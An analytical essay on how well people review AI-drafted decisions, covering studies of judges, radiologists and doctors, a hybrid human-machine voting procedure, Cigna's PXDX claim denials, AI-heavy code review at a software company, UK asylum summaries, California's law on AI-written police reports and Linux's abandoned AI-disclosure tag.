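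The largest experiment with actual judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, and training on how to use it. JudgeGPT is an AI assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings. The second group received JudgeGPT but took only a general course on technology and law. The third took the general course and did not receive JudgeGPT.

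Courts in a district with a median share of judges in the specific-training group resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly and the measured quality of the judges' writing rose slightly, so Mehmood and colleagues found no sign that the extra speed had made decisions worse.

The study's measures could have missed some kinds of harm. Many people never appeal wrong decisions, so a fall in appeals doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. Part of the quality score came from an AI model that rated the text. Experts had validated this method, but such a model can give high scores to well-written text that gets the facts wrong. The judges used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and support their drafting, and the specific training encouraged them to use it for summaries and better wording but not to generate whole texts. The result therefore applies mainly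 to judges who still do much of the writing.

Neither study put errors into a draft ruling and counted how many a judge caught. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews research on AI in bail, sentencing and parole decisions, where software estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. He finds substantial gaps in what we know about how judges respond to AI advice. The available evidence suggests that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

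The modest effects of risk scores on judges are weak evidence that judges would resist a drafted ruling, though they might mean that judges keep their own judgement better than doctors do. A score is easy to set aside because the judge still has to write her own decision. If she is given a finished ruling, she can sign it, and ignoring it would mean hours of extra work.

### How a draft changes the reviewer's mind

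A reviewer could correct every false statement in a draft and still reach a conclusion she wouldn't have reached alone. Judges are open to such influence even without AI. Thomson Reuters' *invisible judgments* describes a study of 167 federal magistrate judges by researchers from Cornell and Vanderbilt universities. Anchoring, the pull of the first number a person sees, affected the judges' decisions, and so did the way a question was framed. If an arbitrator reads a draft award of $60,000 before choosing her own figure, the draft's figure could anchor hers.

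Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, so it has an interest in the article's conclusion that well-designed AI could help judges notice their own biases. The anchoring finding doesn't depend on that conclusion, but the judges in the study weren't reviewing AI drafts.

A change of mind can of course be an improvement. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* recorded radiologists' diagnoses from brain scan reports both with and without help from an AI model, DeepSeek-R1. Out of 500 cases:

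| Diagnosis without AI | Diagnosis with AI | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 362 |
| Wrong | Right | 104 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

The radiologists were right in 386 cases (77%) without AI and 466 (93%) with it. With AI, they corrected 104 of their 114 mistakes and abandoned 24 of their 386 correct diagnoses. Junior radiologists changed their diagnoses more often than senior ones, in 30.0% of cases compared with 21.2%.

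Given these figures, a hospital should use the model. A claimant in court might still object if she were one of the 24, because the judge, who had the power to decide, had reached the right answer and then changed it because of the model's output. The claimant would also find this almost impossible to discover, because courts don't usually record what a judge thought before seeing a draft.

Research on explanations gives little support for the idea that a draft's reasons protect people like her by letting a reviewer see and reject weak arguments. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of an AI system's advice don't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. People also defer more when an answer is hard to check independently. An AI-drafted ruling comes with several pages of explanation and is hard to check because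 the file behind it is long.

The obvious way for reviewers to keep their own judgement is to decide before they see the AI system's advice, and Judge Rodriguez says he sometimes does this. Some experiments use the same order, so that people make their own choice, then see the advice and may revise. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) explains that these designs address two problems, that people accept bad AI advice and that they reject good advice.

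*ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023) used such a design with 50 US doctors. The doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions about risk and treatment, and then reconsidered their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4. This design can measure how far advice moves people who have already given an answer. The study would have needed another group, who saw the advice before answering, to test whether answering first helps people keep their own judgement.

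The brain scan figures suggest that a judge who decides first should remain willing to change her mind when the draft, or her own attempt to edit it, reveals a mistake. If the radiologists had stuck to their first diagnoses, they would have got 24 more cases right but 104 more wrong. Recording the judge's first decision lets her and others see when she has changed it and ask why.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

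Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI system each decide the same case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if not, a second person decides. Every final answer has therefore been reached independently by at least one person.

Suppose the Nevada employment department used this procedure for 1,000 appeals, each of which it must either allow or refuse. Assume a referee is right in 80% of cases and the AI system in 85%, and that their errors are independent. These figures are made up.

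Of 1,000 appeals, the referee and the AI system are both right in 680 (0.80 × 0.85 = 68%) and both wrong in 30 (0.20 × 0.15 = 3%). They disagree in the other 290, and a second referee settles 80% of those correctly, which is 232. The department therefore decides 912 appeals correctly (680 + 232), compared with 800 for one referee and 850 for the AI system alone.

In general, if *h* is a person's accuracy and *m* the machine's, the procedure is right with probability

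*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *hm*(1 − *h*)

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with her, and where only the machine is right and the second person agrees with it.

The closest alternative without AI is a majority vote, in which a third referee votes only if the first two disagree. With the same referees, it gets 896 appeals right and needs 2.32 referees per case on average. The hybrid procedure is slightly more accurate and needs only 1.29 referees per case, so it uses 44% less of their time.

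Much depends on the independence of the errors. Suppose the AI system learned from past referees' rulings and picked up some of their habits. It is still right in 85% of cases, but now it makes the same mistake as the first referee in 100 cases and not just 30:

| Out of 1,000 appeals | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 750 |
| Both wrong, so the error stands | 30 | 100 |
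| Disagree, and the second referee is right | 232 | 120 |
| Disagree, and the second referee is wrong | 58 | 30 |
| **Right in total** | **912** | **870** |

When the referee and the AI system share errors, the department makes 130 mistakes instead of 88, and nobody questions 100 of them. The referee and the system also agree more often, which would reassure a manager who tracked agreement.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on six existing collections of human and machine answers to questions with known outcomes. They compared it with the three-person vote:

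| Task | Gain over the three-person vote, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Skin cancer, dermoscopic images | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, other images | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 7.9 |
| Rearrest of criminal defendants | 2.3 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 10.4 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, ForecastBench | 4.5 |

The procedure also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It beat even a vote among 15 people in all six collections. The gain was smallest for rearrests, the only task in which the machine's answers were slightly more similar to people's answers than people's answers were to each other.

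The researchers calculated these results by combining answers that people had already given separately, so nobody actually worked under the procedure. In a real office, the second referee might learn that a colleague and the AI system had disagreed, and might guess which answer came from which. Of the six machines, only the ForecastBench one was a language model, and none wrote a page of reasons.

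This procedure is harder to apply to rulings because rulings include reasons. A referee and an AI system may both refuse a claim, the referee because the claimant quit and the system because it classified her application as late. The procedure would count this as agreement, although at least one of them may have misunderstood the case. A court could require them to agree on the main findings as well as the outcome, but that would send more cases to the second judge and reduce the savings.

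The procedure fits the duty to weigh the arguments better than ordinary review does, because the first person decides while the outcome is still open. An AI system could then write up the decision, if the law allows it. The person who breaks a tie would also have to read the file, because if she only compared two drafts, she would be checking answers, as in ordinary review.

An institution can also design the procedure to favour the error it considers less harmful. If the machine were set to answer "allow" in every appeal, a claimant would lose only if two referees independently refused her. More people who don't qualify would then receive benefits, and the department would have to decide whether that was worth it.

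### When human judgement lowers accuracy

In all six collections, the machine alone was more accurate than the hybrid procedure, even for rearrests, where the machine was only slightly better than a single person. Adding people made the machine's results worse, although it had improved the results of other people.

The Nevada example shows how this happens. If the AI system's accuracy rises to 95% and the referees' stays at 80%, the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 appeals, and the two referees together correct 32 of them. But in 190 cases the system is right and the first referee is wrong, and the second referee wrongly overrules the system in 38 of those. The department ends up with 944 correct rulings, six fewer than if nobody had reviewed the system's decisions.

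If errors are independent, the procedure is more accurate than the machine alone only while the machine's accuracy, *m*, is below *h*²/[*h*² + (1 − *h*)²], where *h* is the accuracy of each referee. The limit is about 94% for referees who are right 80% of the time and about 84% for those who are right 70% of the time. Above the limit, the procedure is less accurate than the machine alone, so weak referees can worsen the results of even a mediocre machine.

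Earlier research found much the same pattern. Berger and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI systems together often do worse than the better of the two alone. In one trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a gap that chance could explain. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, which also put it well above the doctors who could consult it.

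Results since then are more mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compares several trials and notes that a later one with GPT-4 found a modest improvement. It adds that the benefit may be larger when doctors have training in AI or the system is part of a collaborative workflow. The radiologists who used DeepSeek-R1 gained 16 points. These studies differ in tasks and users as well as models, so we can't attribute the better results to stronger AI. Most of the models are also well behind today's best, which probably give reviewers fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that they could wrongly change.

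None of this settles whether a court should drop human review, even for a system that outperforms its judges on average. Written medical cases have known answers, and forecasters eventually learn what happened, but the warehouse worker's claim can't be checked in either way. A department could establish the correct answers for some benefit claims, such as those that depend on a date or a payment record, and measure whether its referees improve on the AI system.

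## Whether review holds up at large volumes

The reviewers in those experiments usually had only a few drafts to check. In a working office there may be hundreds, because a person no longer has to write each one. Unless the organisation adds reviewers as fast as the number of drafts grows, each draft gets less attention.

### From 20 drafts a day to 200

Suppose a reviewer gets *N* drafts a day, a share *e* of them contain an error, and she catches a share *d* of the errors. She misses *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*) errors a day.

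Her detection rate depends on how long she spends on each draft. Assume that she works eight hours a day, that 5% of drafts contain an error, and that every six minutes of reading halve the chance that she misses it. These figures are made up, but they show what happens as her caseload grows:

| Drafts a day | Minutes for each | Errors in the drafts | Share she catches | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
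| 20 | 24 | 1 | 94% | 0.06 |
| 50 | 9.6 | 2.5 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 5 | 43% | 2.9 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 10 | 24% | 7.6 |

When her caseload rises tenfold, about 120 times as many errors escape. She catches more errors, 2.4 a day instead of 0.9, but on these assumptions she could never catch more than 2.8 a day, however many drafts arrived.

A more accurate drafter can make up for this. With 20 drafts a day, 0.3% of her decisions go out wrong, and with 200 a day, 3.8% do. If the AI system's error rate fell from 5% to 0.4%, only about 0.3% would go out wrong even at 200 a day. A heavy caseload therefore doesn't prove that decisions have got worse. But an organisation needs to know how often its drafts are wrong before it can rely on this, and a reviewer with 2.4 minutes per draft is unlikely to find out.

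The made-up curve is also optimistic, because it shows her catching nearly everything if she has enough time. The doctors who checked replies to patients missed two thirds of the faulty ones, even though they had only 18 messages each.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The most extreme published figures concern the US health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of conditions for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor to be denied. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

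Cigna's doctors denied 300,000 claims in two months and spent a total of 100 hours on them, an average of 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, the denials would have taken 25,000 hours. A single doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period. One former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at a time.

PXDX uses a list and doesn't write reasons, so its denials aren't AI-drafted decisions. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PXDX is even an "algorithm". The case still matters because doctors signed denials in bulk after a computer had selected them. Signing would be just as quick if an AI system supplied several pages of reasons with each denial.

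Cigna disputes the reporting. It told ProPublica the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it never stops anyone from getting care because the review happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where both sides of the lawsuit summarise their positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial only if they agreed with it.

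One second may be long enough to check whether a code appears on a list, though a doctor then adds little to what the computer has already done. But Cigna told patients in its letters that their care was not medically necessary, and a doctor can't always judge that from a code. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with bone pain, took a $350 blood test that confirmed a lack of vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test.

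The expense of careful review had also protected patients, though nobody designed it to. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna paid many small claims. PXDX made denials cheap enough to be worthwhile. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about $2.4 million. It added the test, although the expected saving of roughly $135 a claim was less than the cost of denying one the old way.

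The lawsuit is still some way from trial. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' direct claim for benefits but let part of the case continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The remaining claims are that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and violated California's unfair competition law. Another plaintiff left in August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). On 30 October those two asked to represent 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

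The California court has not yet decided whether the doctors reviewed the claims properly. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that Cigna respond in January 2027 and the patients reply in March. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### Laws that require a doctor

Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The plaintiffs suing Cigna rely on a section of California's Health and Safety Code, which they read as requiring licensed physicians, not computers, to decide what is medically necessary. Cigna can reply that a licensed physician signed every denial. If a law specifies only who must decide, the court has to work out how much that person must do.

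Some rules also set a standard for the quality of the review. ProPublica reports that California requires insurers to give claims a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Dave Jones, a former insurance commissioner there, found it hard to imagine that a review lasting seconds could comply. Maryland requires an insurer's doctors to evaluate each case objectively and flexibly. The state's regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to meet those requirements.

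Regulators can enforce these standards, but an insurer can argue about what "thorough" means for a $350 blood test. A former official who helped conceive PXDX said that colleagues thought it might be in a legal grey zone, and that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

Regulators told ProPublica that they expect doctors to examine patient records, review the coverage policy and use their expertise. A law could turn the first of these into a duty that is easy to check by requiring doctors to open the patient's record before denying a claim, and requiring insurers to log each opening. A sensible minimum review time would be harder to write into law, because some claims take only a minute to review and a doctor could meet any minimum by leaving the file open without reading it.

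### A software company that doubled its output

Researchers can follow review more closely in software, where the systems that store code also record who approved each change. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, which colleagues can comment on and approve before it is merged. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

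The company reached the target in the tenth month:

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Pull requests that at least one other person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
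| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it and found nothing wrong. But if reviewers were checking the extra changes as closely as the others, we would expect comments to rise along with approvals.

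If people were still reviewing 89% of pull requests just before the target, the number that nobody but the author looked at rose about ninefold. By the same rough calculation, the number that received a written human comment rose by about two thirds, so people did more review than before, even though it covered a smaller share of the work.

Careful review didn't get faster either. The slowest tenth of changes that received human comments took at least 63 hours from the first saved work to the merge before the increase and about 73 hours in 2026, after a peak of 114. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass careful review. He and colleagues call the company close to an ideal setting for such a target because it had many new code repositories and no limit on spending for AI tools, so other firms may see smaller gains.

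Public code repositories show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from a few prolific people. Among the heaviest AI users, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the shortfall.

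*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Developers who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members of the project did. In human-only work, outsiders wait longer than core members.

### What a flat revert rate can show

Engineers can undo, or revert, a merged change that causes trouble. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while human review decreased. The AI reviewers may have done the job well, or the AI-written code may have needed less checking. Faults may also have gone unnoticed, since engineers have to discover a fault before they can revert the change that caused it.

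The revert rate can stay the same even when more faulty changes are merged. If 40 of every 1,000 merged changes are faulty, and engineers discover and revert half of them, the revert rate is 2%. If 80 are faulty and engineers discover and revert only a quarter, it is still 2%. Having fewer people read the code could plausibly both increase the number of faulty changes merged and reduce the share that engineers discover.

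Engineers may also repair a fault without reverting the change, especially if an AI system can write the repair in minutes. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at the company, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. But they found that authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is some evidence against a surge in hurried repairs.

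The flat rate makes it unlikely that there was a surge in faults serious enough to break things within days, because somebody would have noticed and undone them. He and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, but add that their measures miss other defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. People affected by benefit and insurance decisions would not have even that much reassurance. People tend to notice when software breaks, but an insurer can't tell a wrongly refused claim from a correctly refused one unless the patient appeals. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial.

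### Asylum summaries in the UK

Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested an AI tool that summarises interview transcripts, some of them 50 pages or longer. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that decision-makers with a summary spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. When the department checked the quality of a sample of decisions, a similar proportion passed with and without the tool.

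But technical specialists had read every summary before the decision-makers saw it, and had removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The trial therefore can't show whether a decision-maker would notice a bad summary, which is what would matter if the Home Office used the tool without the specialists. About 90 in every 1,000 summaries would then be faulty. If the specialists stayed, their time would reduce the saving, because the 23 minutes counts only the decision-makers' time.

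The summaries also didn't say where in the transcript each point came from, so checking a point meant searching the transcript. The designers left these references out to keep the pilot simple. In a survey with 26 replies, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. None of the 11 people the Home Office interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of this. Most of the doctors who missed errors in the patient messages had called the drafts trustworthy.

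In March 2026 the minister still described the summary tool as a pilot (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*), and the department had not put it into operation, according to an undated parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page. A second tool, which finds and summarises information about applicants' home countries, is available to all asylum decision-makers, according to *Automating the hostile environment* by Open Rights Group, which campaigns against such uses of AI. According to a legal opinion publicised by the group and reported by the immigration law website EIN, both tools write new text for the decision-maker to consider and don't merely organise the sources. The group thinks this could help applicants challenge their refusals.

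### What approval rates can't show

An organisation that wants to defend its reviewers will often point to how rarely they change a draft. If a reviewer changes only the drafts in which she finds a real error, the share she changes is *e* × *d*. She approves 99% of drafts whenever that product is 1%, which can happen in very different offices:

| Drafts with an error | Share of errors she catches | Approval rate | Wrong decisions in every 10,000 |
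|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 99% | 0 |
| 2% | 50% | 99% | 100 |
| 10% | 10% | 99% | 900 |

Edit rates have a similar weakness. Doctors in live pilots edited nearly all the AI-drafted messages they sent to patients, but an edit can leave an error in place, as often happened in the simulation. A low override rate may mean that reviewers agree with the system or that they are afraid to disagree, as UnitedHealth's staff may have been.

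We can learn more from successful appeals, though only about the cases that people contest. A later ProPublica article quotes a letter from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who then chaired a congressional committee. She wrote that members of Cigna's private Medicare plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. If PXDX denials were similar, she argued, patients were paying for care that Cigna should have covered. That is a reason to investigate, but the figures come from different plans and from refusals issued before treatment.

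Planting errors is a more direct test. The organisation adds drafts with known errors to the reviewer's queue, counts how many she catches, and withdraws the ones she misses before they take effect. Ten planted errors are enough to identify a reviewer who is barely checking. Someone who catches 90% of errors has about a 93% chance of finding at least eight of the ten, and someone who catches 10% has the same chance of finding two or fewer.

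The organisation can also use the result to estimate how many real errors get through. If *A* is the approval rate and *d* is the detection rate on planted errors, the share of all decisions that go out wrong is (1 − *A*)(1 − *d*)/*d*. With 99% approval and 50% detection, that share is 1%.

If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate makes the reviewer look better than she is. She may also read more carefully when she thinks she is being tested, which makes the estimate less accurate but helps the claimants. The Home Office already had suitable errors in the 9% of summaries that its specialists removed. These were real mistakes by the tool, and the Home Office could have given them to decision-makers in practice cases.

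### Ways to keep the check working

The most obvious remedy is to limit caseloads. In the made-up example, cutting the load from 200 drafts to 50 reduces the share of decisions that are wrong when they go out from 3.8% to 1.6%, but the organisation needs four reviewers to do the work of one. Alan Muney, the doctor who developed PXDX, objected that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and raise the cost of medicine. If an organisation limits caseloads without hiring more reviewers, people wait longer for decisions.

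He and colleagues' data suggest that limiting reviewers' load would address a real shortage of reviewing capacity, since the median reviewer's written comments stayed at about three a month while the load doubled. But the company didn't test a limit, and reviewers with fewer changes might still have approved them without comment.

An organisation can also concentrate its reviewers on the riskiest drafts. Suppose the reviewer with 200 drafts reads only 40 of them, for 12 minutes each, and catches 75% of the errors in those 40. If the 40 contain eight of the day's ten errors, she catches six and four remain, compared with 7.6 if she skims all 200. If the 40 are chosen at random, they contain two errors on average and 8.5 remain, which is worse than skimming. The 40 drafts must contain about a third of the day's errors before this approach does better than skimming.

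The trial in which coloured warnings raised doctors' scores is modest evidence that software can point people to the right cases. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read. Checking a random sample of the drafts judged safe would show whether the selection still works.

A second reader adds little if the two readers only split the time that one would have spent. In the example, one person who reads for 24 minutes misses 6% of errors. If two people read for 12 minutes each, each misses 25%, so together they miss 25% of 25%, which is also about 6%. The second reader has to add something, such as more time, different knowledge or independence from the first. In Van Terheyden's case, the second doctor at Cigna repeated the mistake and the outsider corrected it. Two readers can also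 do worse than one if each reads less carefully because they expect the other to catch errors.

AI systems can check AI drafts at almost any volume, and software companies already rely on them for this. Suppose the 200 daily drafts contain ten errors and an automated checker catches 80% of them. Two errors would escape if the checker worked alone, and 1.5 if the reviewer also spent 2.4 minutes on each draft. When she worked without the checker, 7.6 escaped. On these figures, the checker is a much better use of money than the hurried reviewer.

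The figures apply only if the checker can recognise every kind of error. If it shares half of the drafter's misunderstandings, it can catch only four of the ten errors, and the six it misses include every error caused by a shared misunderstanding. A checker from another developer may share fewer of these misunderstandings. He and colleagues warn that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers. The flat revert rate at their company is consistent with good automated review but is weak evidence for it.

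### The reviewer of record when the checker is an AI system

At the company in He and colleagues' study, nearly a third of pull requests were not reviewed by another person, and late in the study the company began to approve some changes automatically. An AI system had usually read them, but it can't be the reviewer of record, because that role requires a person who can answer for the check. An accurate record of such a change would include the fact that no person reviewed it and the name and version of the system that did.

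A manager still decided that changes of this kind could go through without a human reader. She is responsible for that rule, including whether anyone tested the checker before relying on it, and the company is responsible for the result. She shouldn't be recorded as the reviewer of each change, because she never saw them. That would repeat the problem with Cigna's denial letters, which carried the signatures of doctors who, according to former employees, had never opened the file.

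The developer who submitted the change is a poor candidate too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research which found that when people were involved in AI-written pull requests, they often steered the AI system rather than independently reviewing its code. A developer who gives the instructions, accepts the output and asks for it to be merged can answer for the change as its author of record, but nobody has checked her work.

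Where the law requires a licensed doctor to make the decision, an automated check can't replace her. The insurer can still use the check to find the drafts that most need her attention, provided it gives her time to read them. If she signs the others because they passed the check, the record will list her as the reviewer of cases that no person has read.

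## Whether disclosure and saved drafts improve accountability

The losing party can learn very little about how somebody reached a decision from a signature or a reviewer's approval rate. Some lawmakers and organisations therefore want a fuller record of the AI system's part. Under their rules, the record should include up to four things: a notice that someone used AI, a statement of what the AI system did, a saved copy of its first draft, and the name of a person who vouches for the result. People tend to call all four "disclosure", but an affected person can use each one for a different purpose.

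### A gesture in a police report

Suppose the police arrest a driver, and an AI system drafts the report from the officer's body camera audio. The report says the driver made a threatening gesture. He denies it, but the prosecutor believes the report.

If a police report describes a gesture and carries a notice that AI helped write it, the defendant's lawyer knows to ask whether the software made a mistake, but she can't tell whether the software or the officer wrote that sentence. A statement that the software worked only from sound would help her more, because a microphone can't record a gesture. The saved first draft would show where the sentence came from. If the gesture is in the draft, the software guessed it from what people said. If it isn't, the officer added it, and the lawyer can ask him why, provided the report names an officer who has vouched for it.

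A 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights campaign group, examined Draft One, which Axon sells to police forces. Draft One uses a version of ChatGPT to turn body-camera audio into a draft report and ignores the video. It leaves gaps in brackets for the officer to fill in or delete. The officer signs an acknowledgement that they have reviewed the text and pastes the text into their own report. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

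Axon designed Draft One not to save its drafts, so nobody can obtain them later. One of its product managers told a roundtable that the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and attorneys' offices. Another Axon manager argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version. EFF replied that a Draft One report has two authors, the company's software and the officer, whereas an officer using a word processor revises only his own sentences.

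EFF wants police to stop using AI for reports altogether, so we should expect it to describe Axon's motives harshly. But it also found that even a bare notice, which tells one driver very little, can let an auditor find every report of the same kind. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a notice on each report, and a search for "draft one" found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, didn't require one and told EFF that they couldn't produce a list.

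### California's law on AI-written police reports

California enacted SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). The law, now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, applies to reports that police write fully or partly with AI. Each report must list every AI program used and include the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. The police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI system and which recordings it worked from.

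The law requires a notice, a saved draft and a person who vouches for the facts, but very little disclosure of what the AI system did. The notice uses the same sentence whether the software wrote one line or the whole report, so the driver's lawyer would have to compare the draft with the final version to find out which. When the governor signed the bill, EFF said that judges, defence lawyers and auditors could use the saved draft to see who had written what.

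But section 13663 doesn't itself give the driver a right to see the draft. His lawyer would have to obtain it through the court's usual procedures. The section also requires the agency to keep the first draft but not later ones. An officer who dislikes the first draft can generate a second and edit that instead, and the saved copy would then differ from the text he started with.

The law's definition of AI leaves another gap. It covers systems that write reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, but it doesn't seem to cover an ordinary chatbot that writes a report from an officer's typed notes, even though that report could contain the same invented gesture.

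Under one provision, a draft doesn't count as an officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat a sentence the officer deleted as something he once claimed. This protection is fair, and it removes one reason to get rid of drafts.

In a single case, comparing the draft with the final report may not prove much. If the two match word for word, the lawyer still can't tell whether the officer read the report. Timestamps would help, since nobody can check five pages against an hour of video in two minutes, but the law doesn't require the audit trail to include them.

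Saved drafts are more informative in large numbers. An auditor could take 200 of them, check them against the recordings and list the errors. If the drafts contain 40 errors and 30 are still in the signed reports, the officers caught a quarter of them. An approval rate can't provide this figure, and the auditor doesn't have to plant errors to get it. The law makes such an audit possible but doesn't require one.

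### How Linux gave up its label

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried a notice disclosing AI use and then abandoned it. Contributors send proposed changes to maintainers, who each look after part of the code and decide what to accept. Under the version of the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* released with Linux 7.0 in 2026, contributors who used AI were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and the model. Only a human could add the "Signed-off-by" tag, which certifies where the code came from. That person had to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

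Few people used the Assisted-by tag. In July 2026 one developer counted it on 706 changes in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. The news site LWN later counted it on 1,884 of 18,533 changes for Linux 7.3, about 10%, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Dave Airlie, a maintainer, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors were using AI by then.

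A reader then learns almost nothing from a missing tag. If *p* is the share of changes made with AI and *t* is the share with a tag, the chance that an untagged change involved AI is (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). If Airlie's guess about contributors also holds for changes, that chance is (0.90 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 89%, one percentage point below the 90% for all changes. If AI contributed to only half the changes, the chance would still be 44%.

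Developers gave several reasons for leaving the tag out. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, thought that many didn't know the rule. A networking maintainer wrote that patches most need a tag when they come from inexperienced developers who trust whatever the AI system produces, but that these developers tend to omit it because they are ashamed or want full credit. The same maintainer had set up a script to delete the tags because they advertised AI companies. Another developer pointed out that nobody could enforce the rule, since a contributor can deny using AI and the maintainer has no proof.

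In July Corbet circulated a patch by Christian Brauner that replaced the tool's name in the tag with "LLM" (large language model), and by September the documentation used the shorter form. On 8 October about 30 leading developers met in Prague and agreed to drop the tag. The current documentation no longer mentions it, but still allows only a human to certify a contribution.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued in January that people who send careless AI-written patches don't label them anyway. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that people learn from a rule what the project expects of them, even if some ignore it. He also feared that contributors would resist when a maintainer asked about AI use. Torvalds answered that he expects people to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

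Maintainers can't catch careless contributors with a voluntary label, but a label can help them deal with honest ones, particularly if it describes what the AI system did. Hildenbrand (2026) wanted to distinguish a contributor who had AI translate a message from one who had AI write everything and understood none of it. Konstantin Ryabitsev, another developer, showed that an AI agent could add a note such as "design, codegen, tests" by itself.

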